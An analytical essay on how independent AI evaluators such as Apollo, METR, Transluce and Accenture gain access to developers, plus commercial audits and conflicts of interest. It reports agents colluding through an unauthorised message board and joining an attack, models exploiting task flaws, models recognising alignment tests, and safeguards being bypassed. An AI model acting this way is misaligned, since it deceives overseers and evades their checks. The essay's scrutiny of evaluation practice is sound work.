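In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. The November agreements gave OpenAI much of that control.

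OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but must send it to OpenAI first, and OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That last category is very broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Both groups can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

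Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report could leave out its most worrying results. This is a serious gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see them. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

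Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken, and a company that has attested to something finds it harder to deny later. But if Apollo cannot confirm an employee's warning independently, the warning may reach the public only with OpenAI's agreement. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

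Employees may also hesitate to speak at all. In October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he sees such disputes from the employees' side. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the three employees' colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an outsider.

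### Is this "employee-like access"?

Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening. He considers all four groups good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord but clearly do not meet Altman's stronger pledge. Because OpenAI mentioned only the accord, he suspects the company is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it.

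Transluce agrees about its access, which it described as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, gave more specific objections in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees tell outsiders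 what they are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors had deep access to the most sensitive tools and models relevant to the claims being tested.

Ahmad may be right that access to models and data matters more than access to Slack for some questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a training method rewards deception needs the training records above all. But new employees can generally ask any colleague what has been going wrong, while Apollo's evaluators can ask only those on the list. OpenAI's reply gives a reason for starting cautiously, but it does not show that Altman has kept his promise.

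### Apollo complains in public

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

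Access that narrow was not enough for most of Apollo's assignment. It might help Apollo judge whether one stage of training encouraged subversion, but it could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale's researchers similarly wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims and was less than OpenAI's announcement had promised.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone broke the agreement, or who did. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and described it as a first stage, and Chen's phrase "initial access" suggests that more might follow. This wording left OpenAI a lot of room to decide what it owed Apollo. Talks were continuing as of 5 December.

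OpenAI benefits from having outside assessors even before they find anything. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models, and that it points to outside groups such as Apollo as an alternative. However, Altman has supported some federal rules, and in September he argued for a national framework based on safety cases. Lawmakers may overestimate how much the assessors can see.

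### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had already allowed a much shorter outside investigation in August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, which also published the report, says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July.

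Their main findings were unfavourable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. This is more reassuring than what METR could say about Anthropic in November. But in August METR was answering a narrower question, about what one group of agents had done and why. Its statement about redactions also covers only what the investigators had seen.

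The investigators had too little time to find out how OpenAI had come to build agents that behaved this way. The three of them had at most 18 working days on site between them, over six days. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the causes. A shorter inquiry, METR thought, could give the public the basic facts sooner.

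One reader of the report praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the federal board that investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require it. An airline cannot choose its crash investigators or limit them to six days, whereas METR needed OpenAI's consent to do its work.

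### Do unfavourable findings show independence?

An unfavourable report is some evidence that an evaluator is independent of the developer. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the developer could have kept the matter quiet and on what the evaluator risked by publishing.

By this measure, the August report is moderately good evidence. OpenAI could not have hidden the break-in, because the victim was another company, and OpenAI had already revealed some of the main facts in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Letting outsiders in probably looked better than refusing. However, the report is the only independent account of how many agents took part, and OpenAI might well have preferred to leave that vague.

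OpenAI then agreed to further work with METR, so the criticism did not end METR's access. This may mean that OpenAI accepts criticism, or that after such a public failure it needed an evaluator whom critics already respected. Both could be true, but the second would protect METR less once public attention moved on.

Apollo took a bigger risk by complaining while it was still negotiating for access, and Chen's reply shows that OpenAI resented the complaint. This is strong evidence that Apollo will contradict OpenAI in public, although it has not yet reported anything from the pilot about the models. However independent Apollo is, it also cannot check records that it is not allowed to see.

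Readers also see only the investigations that developers allow. An evaluator whom a company turned away, or who rejected its terms, may leave no report. A few critical reports are therefore much better evidence about the evaluators who wrote them than about how openly the industry treats outsiders.

An evaluator who is willing to criticise is also more believable when reporting favourable findings. METR's judgement about the agents' motives would be easy to dismiss as an excuse if OpenAI alone had made it. Eliot Slater's praise for some German medical reports is more credible than Marie Kopp's praise for the courts because he also published cases that embarrassed the people he was praising.

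### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI has also tried to influence what counts as a good evaluation. On 29 May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform national and international standards. The playbook mainly advises evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and to show evidence that the result is valid.

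Much of the playbook concerns the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. A weak harness can make a capable model look harmless, and so can a tight limit on how much text the model may use. When the British government's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in a hacking test, their performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI therefore tells evaluators to describe such results as a lower bound.

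The playbook also lists ways in which a score can mislead. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded cases where the model had exploited flaws in the tasks. Apollo found no sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately underperformed when a high score might lead to restrictions. But in 52 per cent of those samples the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test, which makes the finding less reassuring.

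This advice is mostly sound, and some of it goes against OpenAI's interests. A company that wanted its models to look safe would not urge evaluators to build the strongest attack they could, or publicise a test in which the AI Security Institute bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI's interests are easier to see in its advice on harnesses. It asks evaluators who test the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own software for AI agents. That is reasonable, since many customers use Codex, but OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing models from different companies. According to the playbook, switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, changed the results of one public test. A rival's model could therefore do worse in Codex than in the software its developer designed for it. OpenAI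 does tell evaluators to report which harness they used, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

The playbook gives little guidance on who should choose the evaluators, pay them or control publication. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. Apollo, METR and Transluce are now investigating this inside OpenAI. A government that based its standards on the playbook alone could have well-designed tests but no rule to stop a developer from choosing a friendly tester.

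OpenAI put its name on the playbook, so readers know whose advice it is, and other experts can argue with its reasoning. A developer knows its own models better than anyone else does, which can make its advice useful but also makes its self-assessments hard to trust.

Apollo Research set out its own standards in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, and warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over a developer's decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo then accepted a pilot whose terms, Apollo said, did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo may have judged that limited access was better than none, but an evaluator can do little to enforce its own standard when the developer controls access. Transluce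 plans to use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to document the conditions it worked under, which should at least let readers see how far those conditions fell short.

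## Certificates and commercial audits of AI systems

Apollo Research and METR write mainly for the public, but many auditors and certifiers sell assurances that clients can show to their customers. A company may quote an auditor in a press release or display a certificate on its website. Few buyers read the underlying document, so they can easily believe that the auditor or certifier checked more than it did.

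| | What the outsider vouches for | What a buyer is likely to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of HireVue's hiring software, published in 2021 | In one kind of hiring, HireVue's ready-made tests matched human scoring and met the main American legal standard on race, ethnicity, sex and age | HireVue's software is unbiased |
| Certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | A named organisation has the policies, records and reviews that the standard requires | The organisation's AI models are safe |
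| Accenture's 2026 appointment as an evaluator at Anthropic | Nothing in itself, because an appointment is not a finding | Independent experts have checked Anthropic's models |
| Certification tied to insurance | A product passed certain tests, and an insurer will pay for certain losses up to a limit | Somebody will pay if the product does harm |

### The audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants, and its clients have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. Applicants record answers to interview questions on a webcam, and some also play games that measure mental abilities. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission. EPIC's *In re HireVue* accuses HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants' qualifications from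 their appearance. HireVue said it had done nothing illegal, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose head, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had written a well-known book on the harm that algorithms do. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers an audit, done in April and May 2020, of one use of the software, the ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked were interviewed in person, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom tests that HireVue builds to predict results such as a recruit's sales.

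ORCAA called the audit "an extended conversation". It interviewed HireVue's staff, one client, a researcher on AI fairness, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It then worked with HireVue to decide which of the interviewees' concerns mattered most and how the company should address them. ORCAA also concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores trained human reviewers would have given, but it published no figures for this. Accurately predicting reviewers' scores does not show that high scorers do the job well. If the reviewers marked people down for an accent, software that accurately predicted their scores would do the same. HireVue was still studying accents when ORCAA wrote its report.

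The legal standard also allows larger differences than the word "unbiased" suggests. Under the "four-fifths rule", each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. A test that 75 per cent of men and 61 per cent of women passed would meet it. HireVue also tested for statistical significance, but it withheld a product only if it failed both tests. If a product failed one, HireVue would advise clients not to use it to reject people.

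HireVue set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse, and the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants had more often given very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap. The groups were then treated more equally, but fewer minority applicants had a person look at their answers. Whether they were better off depends on how well the software scored very short answers.

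### What HireVue told its customers

HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release on 12 January 2021, quoting ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". That finding judges the assessments against HireVue's own advertising. The company also called the hiring that ORCAA had examined "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" example, because there is more to learn from hard cases. That may have made the audit tougher, but it gave HireVue no basis for applying the result to everything it sold.

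SHRM, an association of human resources managers, repeated the favourable phrase without the qualifications in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for likely buyers of such software. An article that Low (2021) reposted accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of taking credit for its expert advisory board without mentioning that the board's specialist in AI fairness had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR".

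ORCAA was more careful than its client. It disclosed that it had taken HireVue's word on whether the company had made the promised fixes. Because HireVue released the full report, critics could compare it with the press release. But ORCAA also wrote that choosing to have an audit, and acting on it, was evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. HireVue later told HR Brew that it had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). On the day of the press release, its chief data scientist, Zuloaga, announced plans in *Industry leadership* (2021) for more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", which seems to presume a favourable result.

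HireVue has since dropped facial analysis, but ORCAA cannot take much credit, since its report lists the change as one that began before the audit. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue for a copy of that report. HireVue also hired a second evaluator to examine whether its tests were valid. The larger change came from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers using such software to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. ORCAA's website now lists New York audits among its services. The city tells auditors which rates to calculate by sex, race and ethnicity, so a reader can compare one product with another, but it sets no rate that a product must reach.

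### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks

ORCAA had no expertise in cybersecurity, so it accepted HireVue's assurances about data security, which included a certificate of compliance with the information security standard ISO 27001. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which extends this kind of certification to AI.

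The standard concerns an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it develops or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, put people in charge, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, testing and the reporting of concerns. The organisation can omit a control if it explains why.

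Independent firms, not the standards bodies, issue the certificates. In the first stage of an audit, the certifier reads the organisation's documents and decides whether it is ready for the second. In the second stage, the certifier interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does what its documents require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it.

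The standard does not require a model to reach any particular score. Suppose a developer decides to release a chatbot only if it refuses at least 60 per cent of requests for help with fraud. The certifier would look for the reasoning behind that figure, a record of the test and approval from someone with authority to release the product. The developer could have all three and still release a chatbot that helps with 40 per cent of the requests. A good certifier might query the figure, but the standard lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

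Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO 42001 certificate for its AI management system, which is how the company organises its work on AI. The American national accreditation board had approved the issuer, Schellman Compliance, to grant such certificates. The announcement was headlined "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI", and a customer could reasonably take "responsible AI" to describe the Claude models, which the certificate did not cover. Anthropic has replaced its leading models several times since.

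In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and a large group of co-authors, many of them from organisations that evaluate AI, warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid when the model changes because it does not depend on how any model behaves.

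### The case for certificates

Unlike a favourable quotation, a certificate is still based on a named, published standard, so a buyer can look up the requirements. A second certifier could repeat the checks and should reach a similar result. The certifier also returns to check again, and a company that has let its procedures lapse can lose its certificate. Neither ORCAA's audit of HireVue nor the American praise for the German sterilisation law had a date for a required review.

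Procedures also matter in themselves, because a developer that records who approved a release and why can more easily trace a mistake and will find it harder to pretend that nobody was responsible. The second stage of the audit also examines much more than the 1933 Eugenical News review, which covered only the text of the law.

Certificates would mislead people less if they showed how much the auditor had taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system within a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is about the best anyone in the industry achieves now. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A buyer who saw "level one" on a certificate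 would at least have reason to ask about the other levels. Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", a danger for any standard that requires mainly documents.

### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, before it announced METR's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

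Accenture also sells Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dario Amodei called it "our largest ever deployment". Some of these staff install Claude for Accenture's clients, including banks and hospitals. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, that would be bad for its parent company's sales. Accenture could also advise a bank to buy Claude while telling it that independent experts are checking the system.

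On the day of the appointment, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter on what makes such work credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which seems to rule out Accenture. The rule is sensible, although several signatories had an interest in a strict one because they work for evaluators that could compete with Accenture. These signatories include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff.

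Accenture may well pass the financial part of Anthropic's own test of independence, since it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive without Anthropic. But the people who run the joint business group have more to lose than Accenture as a whole, and a test of the firm's dependence does not measure this.

Anthropic has been open about part of the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from a shared fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that this concern about direct payment is justified. Anthropic also accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and it has appointed other evaluators who can contradict Accenture. The terms Amodei set out in September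 should cover Accenture as well as METR.

These safeguards are weaker without rules behind them. Anthropic itself says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so Accenture has no published list of requirements that Anthropic could fail and no certificate to withdraw. Accenture does bring staff and experience of how large companies use AI, and a firm of its size could examine far more than METR's team of six. Buyers should wait to see its findings, and the terms on which it published them, before taking any comfort from its name.

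### When the certifier also sells insurance

A certifier has a stronger reason to be careful if it loses money when it is wrong. American fire insurers applied this idea from the 1890s by funding the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of whose founders signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter, is trying something similar for AI agents. It has written a standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance linked to certification. If a certified agent leaks a customer's data, for example, a policy may cover the loss, so an insurer that approved too many unsafe products would pay more in claims.

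The strength of this incentive depends on who bears the loss. A company that designs the policy but passes most of the risk to other insurers has less at stake than its customers may suppose. It can also protect itself by excluding the most dangerous uses, which is cheaper than testing them. Because many agents run on the same few models, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. No insurer could cover a true catastrophe.

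Insurance also works only for harm that somebody can trace and claim for. A business will notice if its AI agent deletes its records, and will file a claim. But a job applicant rejected by biased software will probably never find out about the bias, so an insurer could certify that software for years without losing money.

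## Incentives and independence compared

Two critics of AI evaluators compare them with inspectors in other industries. Gyges holds METR to the rules for accountants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks readers to imagine that the developers were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. He also mentions tobacco, medicines and nuclear technology. Neither critic's argument depends on the American eugenicists, so the comparison with them needs its own evidence, and a pressure counts as common to both periods only if there is evidence of it in each.

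At least four pressures can bias an expert's verdict. The people under review may pay the expert or decide whether the expert can come back. The expert's job prospects, honours and friendships may depend on staying on good terms with them. The expert may also share their beliefs. This is the hardest pressure to notice because someone who already agrees does not feel pushed.

| Pressure | American eugenicists | AI evaluators | Evidence in both? |
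|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by those under review | Kuhl mentions no German government money for Peter or Kopp | Fees for ORCAA and Accenture, free tokens for METR | No |
| Future access | German officials chose whom to admit, but there is no clear case of an American softening a verdict in order to return | Developers can narrow or end access | Only that the hosts controlled access |
| Career and friendship | Honorary degrees, a seat on a German journal's board, success for their own campaigns | Job moves, marriages and friendships between staff | Yes |
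| Shared belief | They believed in sterilisation before Germany adopted it | Many share developers' belief that AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous | Yes, though it often makes evaluators more suspicious |

### Who pays

Nearly all the Americans would have passed a conflict-of-interest check that covered only money from Berlin. They approved of the 1933 law because it carried out their programme in a large and scientifically respected country, which raised their standing at home. Harry Laughlin could even see his own model law in it.

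Money is a more obvious problem for AI evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation mentioned in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, leaving about 166 for outsiders. The same outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the money, and the concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. This does not show that any funder changed a result, but it does mean that several evaluators could run short of money at the same time if one large funder lost interest or took offence.

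Evaluators differ on whose donations they accept. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but Transluce accepts them. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. This money was unrestricted, and Transluce does not let any funder control what it publishes. It took no money from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations.

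Still, an organisation that gets 38 per cent of its income from developers' staff would find that money hard to replace. The imbalance between OpenAI and Anthropic also matters now that Transluce is working inside OpenAI. A suspicious reader might worry more that Transluce will favour Anthropic than that it will be soft on OpenAI. Nobody has produced evidence of either, and readers can raise the question only because Transluce published the figures.

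METR's funding policy used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising appeal, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since given up that source of money, which suggests that evaluators can tighten their own rules without being forced to.

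These rules have a gap. Transluce counts someone as a "developer employee" only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A donor who had left Anthropic a year before giving, with a fortune in its shares, would not appear in the 32 per cent. METR's published rule also mentions only employees. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how the wealth circulates. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, made AI safety a priority and sent supporters to work at AI companies. Some of them became rich, and their donations now support groups that evaluate those companies. Each donation may be generous and come without conditions, but the donors' ability to give again depends partly on how well the companies do.

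### Who gets invited back

Barnes also listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that safety testing depends on companies voluntarily working with outsiders. An evaluator whose research requires unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with their developers, even if none threatens to withdraw access.

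This pressure was much weaker on the American eugenicists. Paul Popenoe and the Eugenical News reviewer could write without German permission, because they needed only the statute and some journals. William Peter and Marie Kopp depended on their hosts during their visits, but neither made a career of going back to inspect the courts. AI evaluators are probably in a more awkward position, because their work gets its value from inside access.

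The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, tried to deal with this in its September letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after a critical report. They also want to rule out any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. These conditions would protect an evaluator's income and legal position, but a developer could still praise a critical report and quietly choose someone else next time.

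### Jobs, marriages and friends

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, but does not name anyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives two examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. In the other example, an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

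Bak-Coleman describes similar movement across the field. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce and later co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance linked to certification. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic fund, and now heads Guidelight, another organisation in the Forum. Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving, the funder whose money comes mostly from Anthropic investors.

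Evaluators' future jobs may affect their independence more than their past ones. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, and that soaring pay at AI companies makes this harder. So most skilled evaluators could probably earn far more at a company they might have to judge. A few will eventually want such a job, and a reputation for being difficult would not help them get it.

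AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point. Eliot Slater learned how doctors really reported patients because he worked among German psychiatrists who trusted him. A visitor without those ties would probably have heard much less. Similarly, someone who has trained a model at OpenAI will know which records to ask for.

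Career and friendship are the best-documented pressures common to both periods, but their effects are hard to measure. Laughlin admired German eugenics long before Heidelberg offered him a degree. Charles Goethe's letter crediting E. S. Gosney with influencing Hitler's programme shows how much the connection pleased them, though Gosney's foundation had favoured sterilisation from the start. Among AI evaluators, METR questioned Anthropic's account of itself even though METR staff had friends there. Readers have good reason to want such ties disclosed, but knowing about them does not show what a particular verdict would have been without them.

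### What evaluators believe

The American eugenicists' beliefs inclined them to approve, while many AI evaluators hold beliefs that incline them to be suspicious. METR says it studies AI agents to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them, and warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems far more capable than people. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders can yet verify much of what developers claim, and thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

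Popenoe would probably not have written anything like this about the diagnosis of feeblemindedness. Experts who tell the public that their field's methods are immature give up some authority, which makes them easier to believe.

But suspicious experts can still share assumptions with the people they judge. Dario Amodei also believes that advanced AI is dangerous and that AI is speeding up its own development. An evaluator who agrees with him on both points may look very hard for signs of runaway progress and much less hard for harms that neither of them worries about. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that did not build it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said that many evaluations omit such things as how much a model's answers vary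 with the wording of a request. (Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in finding fault with other people's.)

Critics disagree about which belief has narrowed the evaluators' view. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, and objects to a field built on money given to prevent it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes the danger of extinction seriously and makes almost the opposite complaint, that evaluators let companies carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. It argues that companies should have to prove their systems are safe. Both critics could be right that evaluators share an outlook, but their accounts of what is wrong with it conflict.

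The narrowing is also far from complete. Transluce has published an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, which has little to do with losing control of AI. The views of the Americans who vouched for the German law varied less. They disagreed about Hitler, about Jews and sometimes about compulsion, but none of them seems to have doubted that the state should reduce the number of children born to people it considered defective.

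### AEF-1, rule by rule

The AI Evaluator Forum has written its own standard for independence, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have started using it. People involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to the standard after his first article, but it did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard is about 19 pages long, while the equivalent policy for medical journals is about one, and that its 39 references largely ignore decades of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

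**Control.** Rule 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the rule does not stop a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic without breaking it, though rule 2.4(3) would require the group to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. American heart specialists are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

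Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small investor may have very little. But an assessor that has taken a rival's money may also have a motive to be too harsh, which most discussions of independence overlook. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

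Under rule 2.3 an evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce's policy, written to meet this rule, removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. METR's policy has a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff must write down the full details of any possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it, and people tend to trust the fairness of their friends and colleagues more than a stranger would.

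Rule 2.4(5) covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found three cases in which an evaluator had ties to the company being evaluated. Luke Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but his former job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. In the third case, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job,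 but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

The third case is the most troubling because a possible employer was also the subject of the evaluation. However, Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though this checklist question did not require it. That is much better than not disclosing them, but a stricter rule would have taken the evaluator off the project.

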